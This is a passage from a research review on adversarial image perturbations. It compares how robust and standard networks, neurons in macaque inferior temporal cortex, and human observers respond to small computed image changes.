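Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that this assumption can fail. They looked for small changes to handwritten digits that would make people read them as different digits. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, after slight shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit on the size of the change allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

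| How the digits were altered | Largest change to a pixel | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| By program, few pixels changed | No limit | 55% |
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Robust networks mostly kept the original label. One of them had a mathematical proof that it would give the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong property for these images, because the network keeps its answer after the digit has changed.

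Standard networks did better on this test. For digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, a standard network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Ordinary test images do not reveal the problem because the digits in this collection are so neat that none falls in the disputed region. A network can even rely on features that people would consider irrelevant. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this collection and is very hard to change with a small perturbation.

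A better choice of budget would not remove the conflict, because around most images some harmless changes are larger than the smallest change that replaces the object. A budget small enough to exclude every replacement leaves out larger harmless changes that may still fool the network, while one big enough to include those changes also requires the network to ignore some replacements. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone with such a measure could classify an image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

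Photographs have the same problem at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry with one of 22. Random changes of the same sizes were imperceptible. The usual ImageNet budget allows less than a third as much, so most photographs probably keep their true class within it, though an attacker could erase a very small object. The label of the original bananas is therefore a reasonable standard for the crocodile conjecture, but it becomes less reliable at larger budgets, where perturbations are most likely to affect people.

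### Attack images that people also get wrong

Even the usual budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value, seems large enough to change what some images show. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best network with AutoAttack, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team then tried to classify those images. They were right about 64% of the time on average, and each did much worse on the attacked images than on the originals.

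Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole test at 90.46% by assuming that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right. The true figure could be lower, since people misclassify some photographs this small even before an attack.

The researchers attribute this limit of about 90% to images that no longer fit their labels. They counted 727 images as invalid because fewer than two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. Some of these images showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example when the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

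Both the people and the network were wrong about these deceptive images if the original label is the standard, but right if the standard is human judgement of the altered image. By the second standard, part of the network's measured vulnerability disappears. Leaving out all 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

Three raters from one research team are too few for a precise estimate, and they were classifying images designed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues say that the figures do not show how people would perform on images designed to fool people. The result still weakens the claim that people keep the right category. Unlike the altered panda, which came from a standard network and left people's answers unchanged, these perturbations came from a very robust network, and many of them changed what people saw.

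### Large changes that leave a network's answer the same

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by searching for changes of at least a given size that would leave the network's correct label in place. At each step, the algorithm lowered the loss for the correct label and, if the altered image was too close to the original, moved it further away. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the correct label with almost complete confidence even when the change had an ℓ2 size of 16, about nine times what the usual budget allows.

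In a pilot study, five people classified a sample of the images and could answer "cannot tell". Borji also showed them images with random noise of the same size.

| ℓ2 size of the change | Network | People, reversed attack | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

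The human figures are rough because they rest on only 260 judgements, but the decline is far too steep to be due to chance. Random noise lowered human accuracy about as much, so people's failure needs no special explanation. The network's success depended on which changes were chosen. A second network, which played no part in choosing them, was right on only 48.5% of the images at size 16. Adversarial training made no difference to the attack, which also succeeded every time on a network with 45% accuracy under PGD.

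On the largest changes, the network scores 100% against the original labels and people score 8%. This does not show that the network has better vision, because Borji used its own gradients to find images that it would get right. Comparisons that use images chosen to make a network fail are biased in the same way, but in favour of people. The experiment also shows that a constant answer is not always desirable, because "cannot tell" is the better response once an image has turned into coloured noise.

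### From stable answers to stable representations

Even if people keep the right category under every small perturbation, the representation in IT could still be unstable, because a population's response can change a lot without changing the readout. Guo and colleagues found that IT sites were far more sensitive than they had expected, and they suggest two explanations. Primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, or an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole IT population or in a later area. If the correction happens in a later area, a network that copied IT and added an ordinary classifier would lack the mechanism that makes people robust.

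Human stability may also come from processes that a representation of a single glance leaves out. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people move their eyes to explore a scene, and that the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones. If people correct a misleading first impression by looking again, a network that imitates only the first 100 milliseconds of the response would not acquire that ability.

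Copying the brain would also remove a protection it certainly has, which is that nobody can compute its gradients. Anyone with a faithful software copy could run white-box attacks on it, and a perturbation that fooled an exact copy would also fool the original.

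## How small image changes affect neurons in monkey visual cortex

If people give stable answers because their neural representations are stable, small image changes should barely affect neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Guo and colleagues tested this in 2022 by designing image perturbations for individual recording sites in a macaque's IT cortex. The sites' responses changed much less than those of units in a standard network, but slightly more than those of units in robust networks. The experiment did not show whether the perturbations change what the animal sees.

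### Attacking neurons without their gradients

The monkey kept its eyes on a dot while images appeared one after another, each for 100 milliseconds followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. It did not have to judge the images. Electrodes recorded activity at 21 neural sites in IT, and the response to each image was the firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

Computing an effective perturbation requires gradients, so Guo and colleagues attacked an encoding model of the sites instead. They built it on a robust network and improved it over six days with a repeated procedure:

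1. Record the sites' responses to a set of images.
2. Fit the model to the responses collected so far.
3. Use projected gradient descent on the model to find perturbations, within a pixel budget, that should change a site's response the most.
4. Show the perturbed images to the monkey, record the responses, and return to step 2.

The repetition matters because an attack searches for images on which the model predicts extreme responses, and some of those predictions will be wrong. For example, the model might predict that a perturbation will add 100 spikes per second when the site's response actually rises by only 20. Refitting the model to the monkey's recorded responses makes it rely less on the features that caused the error, so the next attack has to use others.

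### Measuring a site's sensitivity

The measure of sensitivity applies the worst-case definition of robustness to a single response. For site i and image x, it is

sensitivity = [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x + δ) − rᵢ(x)| ] / sᵢ

where rᵢ is the site's average response and sᵢ is the spread of its responses to unaltered images. Higher values mean less robustness.

Dividing the change in response by the spread of responses to ordinary images puts neurons and network units on the same scale. If a neural site's responses have a spread of 40 spikes per second and a perturbation changes its response by 60, its sensitivity is 1.5. A network unit whose output has a spread of 0.2 and changes by 0.3 has the same sensitivity.

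Another problem is that neural noise can make a site look sensitive when it is not, because the formula uses the absolute size of the change. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on a site, but noise makes the measured change +6 spikes per second half the time and −6 the other half. The average absolute change is then 6 spikes per second rather than 0.

Guo and colleagues avoided this by multiplying each measured change by a sign that does not depend on the measurement noise, instead of taking its absolute value. Random errors then cancel in the average, and the site in the example would score zero. If the sign is wrong for some images, real changes count as negative, so the method can underestimate a site's sensitivity, but noise does not inflate the estimate on average.

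### How sensitive the sites were

At equal perturbation budgets, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50. This partly supports the common belief that primate vision is more stable than artificial networks. But the sites were slightly more sensitive than the units of robust networks.

The true difference between IT and robust networks is probably larger, because an attack through an imperfect model gives only a lower bound on the sites' sensitivity. Recording from sites instead of single neurons may also hide some sensitivity, because a perturbation that excites one neuron and suppresses its neighbour may hardly change the combined signal at the electrode.

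The conference listed the talk as *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*. In the published version, Guo and colleagues wrote "may already be" instead of "are already", which better suits evidence from 21 sites in one monkey. Even the weaker claim gives reason to doubt the plan to make networks robust by copying IT, since adversarial training seems to produce units at least as stable as IT neurons.

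Guo and colleagues also compared the changes in firing at 17 of the sites with those sites' category preferences, because sensitivity scores do not show what a change in firing signals to the rest of the brain. One site normally responded most to pressure gauges, but a small perturbation could make it respond even more strongly to a picture of a dog.

| ℓ2 budget | Average change per value, if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image | Result |
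|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7/255 | People detected the change 51% of the time, near chance |
| About 2.5 | 1.6/255 | Responses to non-preferred images rose to the level for preferred ones |
| 10 | 6.6/255 | Responses reached about 310 spikes per second, against 216 for preferred categories |

A budget of 2.5 is less than 2% of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs and less than half the ℓ2 size the usual ImageNet budget allows. At a budget of 10, the sites responded about 44% more strongly than they did to their preferred categories.

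The detection test covered only a budget of 1, so it does not show whether people would notice the larger perturbations. In a pilot experiment in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, a budget of 5 was below people's threshold for detecting the added noise. Those perturbations came from different models, but the result suggests that many people would not notice a budget of 2.5 either, though a budget of 10 may be visible.

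The same study applied this measure of sensitivity to encoding models of human brain scans. It treats the high sensitivity of standard models as a clear difference from the brain, because it assumes that brain responses resist small, irrelevant changes. The recordings from IT weaken that premise. A model whose predictions never changed under a budget of 2.5 would be a poor model of these sites. The problem with standard networks is the degree of their sensitivity, which is about ten times too high. The encoding-model study made no new brain recordings, so it cannot show how much the scanned areas would respond to such changes.

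### A paradox and an objection

Guo and colleagues presented their result as an apparent paradox. Primate perception seems robust, yet "its fundamental units of computation are far more sensitive than expected".

They suggested that either perception is less robust than it seems or the brain corrects the errors before they affect a decision. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because the monkey made no decisions about the images.

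Lonnqvist and colleagues replied that there is no paradox if IT spreads category information over many neurons. They inferred that it does by assuming that the monkey still recognised the perturbed dog as a dog. The only alternative they saw was that IT does not represent category at all, which would contradict decades of recordings.

The argument depends on an assumption about the monkey's perception that nobody had tested. If the assumption is right, the conclusion is close to Guo and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the population of neurons as a whole makes up for errors at individual sites. Evidence from ordinary recognition also suggests that the brain relies on many neurons, since Majaj and colleagues estimated that about 60,000 would be needed to match human accuracy.

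Lonnqvist and colleagues still thought the experiment important for comparisons between networks and brains. If category information is spread across IT, a small sample of sites may miss much of it. A network that predicts those sites well could then be a poor model of the whole population. They called for larger recordings and more comparisons based on behaviour.

Whether sensitive neurons make perception less robust depends on how the image changes that most affect one neuron relate to those that most affect other neurons. Lonnqvist and colleagues reject the link between sensitive neurons and less robust perception.

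Take 100 units, each with a readout weight of 0.1, and suppose that the best perturbation for any one unit shifts its response by one standard deviation. If responses change in proportion to the perturbation, the largest shift that one perturbation of the same size can cause in the readout is as follows:

| Best perturbations for the 100 units | Largest shift in the readout |
|---|---|
| All the same | 10 |
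| Unrelated (at right angles to each other) | 1 |
| Opposite, in 50 pairs | 0 |

If the perturbations are unrelated, the attacker has to split the budget among 100 perpendicular directions. Each direction gets a tenth of the total length, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. Every unit then moves by 0.1 standard deviations, and the readout moves by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

An experimenter who attacked one unit at a time would measure the same sensitivity in all these cases, so Lonnqvist and colleagues are right that the recordings do not determine how robust perception is. But perfect cancellation requires a special arrangement, while a readout from unrelated units is as sensitive as the units themselves if their responses vary independently across images. If the units tend to respond alike to ordinary photographs, the readout varies more from image to image, and a shift of 1 is smaller relative to that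 variation.

### Larger changes that affect people too

Two years earlier, Li Yuan and colleagues had altered pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise patterns to make each look like something from another chosen category. They recorded how monkey neurons responded to the altered pictures and tested how people categorised them. Several of their methods changed people's answers with much smaller image changes than random noise required.

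Guo and colleagues report that these changes had ℓ2 sizes of 21.4 to 43, about 9 to 17 times the size limit at which changes raised neurons' responses to non-preferred images to the level for preferred ones. Changes this large can alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned a picture of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple with a change of 19. A person who gives a new answer after a change of 30 may be describing the altered picture correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence that human vision makes mistakes.

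The study also measured neurons in monkeys and decisions in people. It shows that computed image changes can affect both, but not that the changes in the monkeys' neurons caused the changes in people's answers.

### Moving several sites in a chosen direction

Recording several sites at once and trying to control them together is a more direct way to study the population. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) did this in six experiments on three macaques, reported in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They selected sites with reliable responses, usually about ten per experiment, and treated the responses to an image as a point in a space with one dimension per site. They aimed to move the point far in a chosen direction and as little as possible in any other.

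Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to 10,000 to 11,000 natural images, showing each image twice. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and used it to perturb new images. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and perturbed images, typically about 40 times each in random order.

They transformed the responses to remove the correlations between sites, then measured them in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 natural images. A site's ordinary responses, from weakest to strongest, span roughly 4σ.

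If Δ is the change in the population's response and û is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, then

intended shift = Δ · û

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖₂ / √(n − 1)

where n is the number of sites. The first formula gives the movement in the chosen direction. The second takes all the remaining movement and scales it by the number of other directions, so that populations of different sizes can be compared. An optimisation program made the predicted intended shift as large as possible while keeping the predicted side effect within a limit of 0.1σ to 0.5σ.

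In the simplest experiment, the goal was to raise one site's response and leave the other six unchanged. The researchers tried this with three target sites and 50 images:

| Target site | Responses to original images (spikes per second) | Average response to perturbed images | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

On average, the perturbations drove the first two sites beyond their strongest responses to the original images and the third close to its strongest. The other sites' responses usually changed little. This rules out both extremes in the example of 100 units, at least for the recorded sites. If two sites had the same best perturbation, or exactly opposite ones, no small image change could alter one site's response without altering the other's.

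Four other experiments used directions that combined up to five of ten sites. The average intended shift was 2.7σ, about two-thirds of a site's ordinary range. This was 2.6 times the side effect when Gaziv and colleagues calculated the side effect for each image separately, and 4.9 times when they first averaged the changes over images. Averaging shrinks the side effect because it points in different directions for different images and partly cancels. A brain area that combined signals over one or two seconds might benefit from the same cancellation.

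These ratios make the control look more precise than it was, because the unwanted movement was small in any single direction but considerable in total. With ten sites, the formula divides the total unwanted movement by √9, or 3. A ratio of 2.6 means a scaled side effect of about 1.0σ, so the total was about 3.1σ, slightly more than the intended 2.7σ. After averaging over images, the total was about 1.7σ.

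The average shift was also probably larger than a random set of directions would have given. The model ranked 637 possible directions by how far it predicted the population could be moved along each. In three of the four experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tested the eight highest-ranked directions and the two lowest-ranked. In the fourth, they sampled evenly from the whole ranking. The monkeys' responses largely matched the model's order.

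The model usually predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the recordings showed. To see how much of this gap came from fitting, the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated sites taken from the same network they had used to design the perturbations. Even with as many fitting images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended shift to side effect was one-fifth of the predicted value. Real monkeys also differ from the network in other ways. A more accurate model would probably produce stronger perturbations, so larger shifts in IT are likely possible.

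Another experiment imitated the way eyes explore a scene during natural viewing. The researchers cut eight pieces from each of 12 smartphone photographs and showed them in a fixed order, each for about 180 milliseconds. Perturbing the pieces shifted the responses of six sites by about 2.9σ, similar to the 3.2σ in the usual setting. The team also reproduced the shape of the MIT logo in the population's responses, one column at a time.

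The perturbations had to be computed in advance, separately for each image. When the researchers used the model to search for one fixed perturbation that would work on every image, the predicted effect was close to zero. They focused on raising neural responses because preliminary work had suggested that lowering them was harder.

### How far population control answers the objection

Gaziv and colleagues show that one image change can shift the responses of several IT sites together in a chosen direction. The effects on different sites therefore do not have to cancel, as they would if IT always corrected errors within small groups of neurons. Such a coordinated change could affect a readout of IT activity, and attacks on single sites had not demonstrated one.

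But ten sites are a tiny part of a population that sends signals through about 10 million neurons. If a shift with a Euclidean length of 2.7σ is spread equally across five neurons, each moves by 1.2σ. A readout with 60,000 equal weights of about 0.004 then moves by only about 0.025 standard deviations.

The effect on a decision therefore depends almost entirely on neurons that the researchers did not record. The perturbations must have changed the activity of many of these neurons too, since the whole visual system receives the same image, but those changes could have moved the readout either way or left it unchanged. The researchers also chose directions based on how activity at the recorded sites could change, without considering which directions separate object categories. Even a larger shift would not change the animal's choice if it were in a direction that the brain does not use for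 recognition.

The size of these image changes is also harder to judge, because the optimisation limited side effects on neurons but not the size of the perturbation, and the paper gives no pixel budget or detection test. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible on visual inspection. They suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to nearly the same percept, which would explain how strong changes in neural activity could go unnoticed. This fits the view of Lonnqvist and colleagues, but the monkeys only had to look at the images, and Gaziv and colleagues leave tests of perception to future work.

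### Changing IT activity and measuring the animal's choices

Other researchers have measured decisions while changing IT activity directly. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers passed small electrical currents through electrodes in the visual cortex of two macaques. A model predicted how stimulation at each site would change the animals' perceptual choices.

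Stimulation changed the choices significantly, and sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger real ones, although the model overestimated the size of the effects. The researchers could also shift choices in a chosen direction. To interpret the effects, they generated images from the simulated activity. When they simulated stimulation in a region that responds most strongly to faces, faces and facial features appeared or grew larger in the images.

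These results make it harder to argue that changes in high-level visual cortex are harmless because later areas correct them. If later areas always did so, stimulation would not have affected choices. But an electric current activates many neighbouring neurons at once, in patterns that perhaps no image can produce. Later areas could fail to correct these patterns and still correct the ones that small image changes cause.

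Optogenetics makes neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on. Researchers have used it to activate about a cubic millimetre of a monkey's IT cortex, then used the animal's behaviour to search for image changes that resemble the effect of the stimulation. The resulting images give some idea of what the monkey saw during the stimulation. Unlike an adversarial attack, which limits the image change from the start, this method starts with a change in neurons and looks for a matching image change, however visible.

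Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, report that a monkey's ability to detect direct stimulation of IT also depends on the image it is viewing. The monkey may therefore notice a change of a given size in IT while viewing one image and miss it while viewing another, so the size of the neural change alone cannot predict its effect on perception.

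Deciding between Guo and colleagues' two explanations would require recording from IT while a monkey does a recognition task with images perturbed by no more than a stated amount. If the responses of many sites moved towards the wrong category but the monkey still chose correctly, a later stage would have to be correcting the error. If the monkey's choices changed too, perception would be less robust than it seems.

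## Whether small image changes can fool people

The monkeys in these recordings only had to look at the images, but people can report what they see. Several groups have tested how people judge images that a program altered or created to mislead a network. The results depend heavily on the task, the size of the change and the network used to compute it.

| Study | Task | Viewing time | ℓ2 size of the changes |
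|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Guess a network's label | Unlimited | Up to 55 or 145 |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Choose between two categories | 63–71 ms | Up to 49 or 61 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Choose which of two versions of a photograph looks more like a category | Unlimited | Up to 3, 6, 12 or 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues (2023) | Choose among nine categories | 200 ms | Mostly 30 or less |

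The last column gives the size each change would have on a 224 by 224 colour image. The sizes in the first three rows are upper limits, reached only if every altered value changes by the full amount allowed. For comparison, the usual ImageNet budget is at most 6.1, and people tolerate random changes of up to about 30.

### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online. They told most of them about a machine that names pictures but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess what the machine had called each picture. In four of the eight experiments, the pictures were 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that AlexNet confidently labelled as objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel.

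Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement:

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | AlexNet's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | AlexNet's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
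| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

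The share of people above chance makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would meet this criterion without seeing the images. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on half or more of the images.

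People's agreement with the network also depended on the other labels they could choose from. The network labeled one pattern, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. That is a sensible choice among random alternatives, but Dujmović and colleagues offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also have such a curve. Across ten patterns, average agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones; guessing would give 25% in either case. The network had chosen its labels from 1,000 categories with over 99% confidence.

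People's agreement with the network also depended on the choice of images. Dujmović and colleagues had several patterns for each of the ten categories, and asked people which looked most and least like the category. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was at chance for static-like images that the researchers made themselves. The researchers concluded that people make educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, which fit many categories, while the same features are decisive for the network.

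Dujmović and colleagues doubt that such disagreements arise mainly from the limits of human eyesight, which Zhou and Firestone had mentioned. The same algorithm produced some patterns that people could decipher and others that they could not. Other attacks fool networks with changes that anyone can see, such as giving an object a new colour or pose.

These experiments reveal little about robustness to small changes. The abstract patterns have no original images to compare them with, and the attack on the digits altered up to 14% of their pixels. Changing 14% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 colour image from black to white gives an ℓ2 size of 145, more than the typical distance between two photographs. The small patches covered about 2% of the pixels, which gives an ℓ2 size of at most 55, and some looked like miniature versions of the wrong object.

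The task also measured resemblance more than recognition. People who saw an altered digit could not choose the original digit, so they had to say what else it looked like. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, whereas a network has to output a label, which cannot show that difference.

They also conjectured that people would find that images altered by stronger attacks resemble the target category. These attacks would use visible perturbations that still work after the image is transformed or shown to another network, and that fool a system as accurate as people on a wide range of images.

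### Errors at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations can make people misclassify images, as well as see resemblances to another category. They showed 38 people images for 63 milliseconds or, in some sessions, 71 milliseconds, each followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. People then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. With such brief exposures, they made errors even on unaltered photographs, so a weak effect of the perturbations could still change the error rate.

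The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten standard networks at once, hoping it would also fool people. The perturbation budget was 32/255, which made the changes noticeable but, in the researchers' judgement, too small to alter what the picture showed.

Any visible disturbance might cause errors by spoiling the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues ran a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same size and mixture of coarse and fine detail but no longer lines up with the object. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the unflipped attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

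The effect on people was much weaker. In a later analysis of the same data, Veerabadran and colleagues estimated that the upright perturbations caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the flipped ones.

This difference could arise even if the dogs did not look like cats. With only two options, anything that hides the dog produces more "cat" answers, and an upright perturbation may cover a distinctive part of the animal that a flipped one leaves visible. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran another test in which neither option was right. They perturbed a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards either "cat" or "dog", with a slightly larger limit of 40/255, and asked people which of the two it was. Hiding parts of the aeroplane should not favour either answer, but people chose the target category significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect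 was clearest in their fastest answers.

Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with enough time would generally see the right object, perhaps because of feedback in the brain. But they also considered it possible that these people would be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that cannot be found using feedforward networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit. People still made more errors with the upright perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). The 4.6-point difference is within the range estimated for brief viewing, so extra time does not seem to remove the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues think the result suggests that some of the original effect may have come from the perturbations hiding parts of the object.

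### Biased choices without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes, altering each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a 0–255 scale. When people can look at a single clear photograph for as long as they like, they answer according to the object in it, so a faint perturbation is unlikely to affect their answer. The researchers therefore showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given category. Since the object was the same in both, only the perturbations could favour one over the other.

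They ran three main experiments online, each with nearly 400 people:

- Both versions showed, for example, a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it, and people chose the more cat-like version.
- The photograph showed something other than a cat. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
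- One version had a perturbation towards one wrong category, such as "sheep", and the other towards another, such as "chair". People judged which version was more sheep-like in some blocks of trials and which was more chair-like in others.

In the first experiment, people could have preferred the sharper picture. The second experiment flipped the perturbation, which kept its size and statistics the same, but people might have chosen whichever version looked more distorted. In a further test, the unflipped versions did look more distorted, but people were not choosing on that basis. The third experiment rules out both explanations, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on the question. Its weakness is that the question can be strange, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

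If the perturbations had no effect, people would choose the version favoured by the networks 50% of the time. Averaged over the four budgets, they chose it about 53% to 55% of the time in the first experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at a budget of 2/255, where the perturbations had an ℓ2 size of at most 3.

At that smallest budget, people in the third experiment chose the favoured version on 52% of trials, and a network not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If an observer chooses the favoured version whenever they detect the difference and guesses otherwise, these scores correspond to detecting the difference on 4% and about 71% of trials.

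The bias is small but well established, since it appeared in large samples and for every target category tested. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, people made relatively few errors even at a perturbation budget of 16/255, so the bias does not mean that they mistook one object for another.

The type of network also mattered. Some networks replace convolution with self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. When Veerabadran and colleagues paired perturbations from the two types of network, both aimed at the same category, people usually judged the self-attention version to be more like that category. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges. But the blur that Elsayed and colleagues had added to imitate the eye made no clear difference to the human bias.

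### Perturbations from robust networks

In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects when they computed perturbations on robust networks. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions, trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They designed some perturbations only to lower the network's score for the correct category, and others to raise its score for a chosen wrong one.

The 119 participants took part online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask afterwards, then chose among dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. The researchers included simple pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered without paying attention. If someone guesses on a fraction γ of trials, then

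observed rate = (1 − γ) × true rate + γ/9

and solving for the true rate removes the guesses. The correction was minor, since the average γ was 4.9% and the median was zero.

Perturbations of ℓ2 size 30, generated using the network trained at a budget of 3, caused about 90% of people's answers to no longer match the original photograph's category. When the perturbation targeted a wrong category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size generated using the standard network barely affected people's answers.

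The size of the image changes alone cannot explain the effect. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports an error rate of 11.6% on unaltered photographs and 13.4% on photographs with random changes of size 30. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, did not make people choose that category more often.

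People therefore resisted images like the altered panda partly because attacks from standard networks transfer poorly. The new results also fit Zhou and Firestone's conjecture better than their own images did, because robust networks produced perturbations that transferred well and that people could interpret.

In a follow-up at a budget of 20, the perturbations disrupted people's answers about as often when images were shown for 800 milliseconds as for 200. The starting photograph also made little difference. At a budget of 30, people chose the target category 51% of the time when the starting images came from other collections of the same animals, and 55% when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Gaziv and colleagues use the term "wormholes" for these small changes that move an image from one perceived category to another.

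People were still more robust than a second robust ResNet-50 tested with the same transfer attacks. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the network's.

This factor of two applies to one network design and one method of attack. Networks with better defences might match people or do better. But a ResNet-50 is only a rough model of human vision, so Gaziv and colleagues regard their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds.

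Gaziv and colleagues' results do not refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, which concerned changes of at most 0.01 per value, or an ℓ2 size of up to 3.9. A perturbation of size 30 is almost eight times as large. They estimated that even their most effective network needed a budget of about 9 before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the same changes work on everyone, since the researchers pooled answers across people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes experiments with images on the border between two of a network's categories, such as bird and monkey. Fitting a network further to one person's answers improved its accuracy by about 2%, so people seem to differ somewhat in how they see such images.

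### Wrong answers or different pictures

Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the category of the original photograph. This standard is doubtful for perturbations of size 30, since even smaller ones can replace the object altogether. If a perturbation turns a bird into a recognisable dog, a person who answers "dog" may be describing the picture correctly.

The results on viewing time support this interpretation. Elsayed and colleagues argued that their perturbations left the true category unchanged because people without a time limit generally still saw it. But people who saw the images of Gaziv and colleagues for 800 milliseconds were no more likely to name the original category than people who saw them for a quarter of that time. Someone with unlimited time to study an image closely might still recognize the original category.

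One can also argue that the images fool people. The camera recorded a bird, most pixel values in each photograph changed only slightly, and random changes of the same size barely affect people's answers. On this view, a robust network has identified and altered the few features that people rely on most, as a good visual illusion does.

The disagreement is partly about which label is correct, and more data of the same kind will not settle it. Elsayed and colleagues note that research on people with unlimited time will need a measure of the true category that doesn't rely on people's judgement. Whichever label is correct, some changes of size 30 alter people's answers, though many researchers had assumed that none would.

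Smaller changes avoid most of this difficulty. Changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 cannot plausibly turn a photograph of an omelette into one of a cat, so the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found, though only two percentage points, must come from how people see the picture. So far, image changes have had large effects on people only when they were big enough to put the correct label in doubt.

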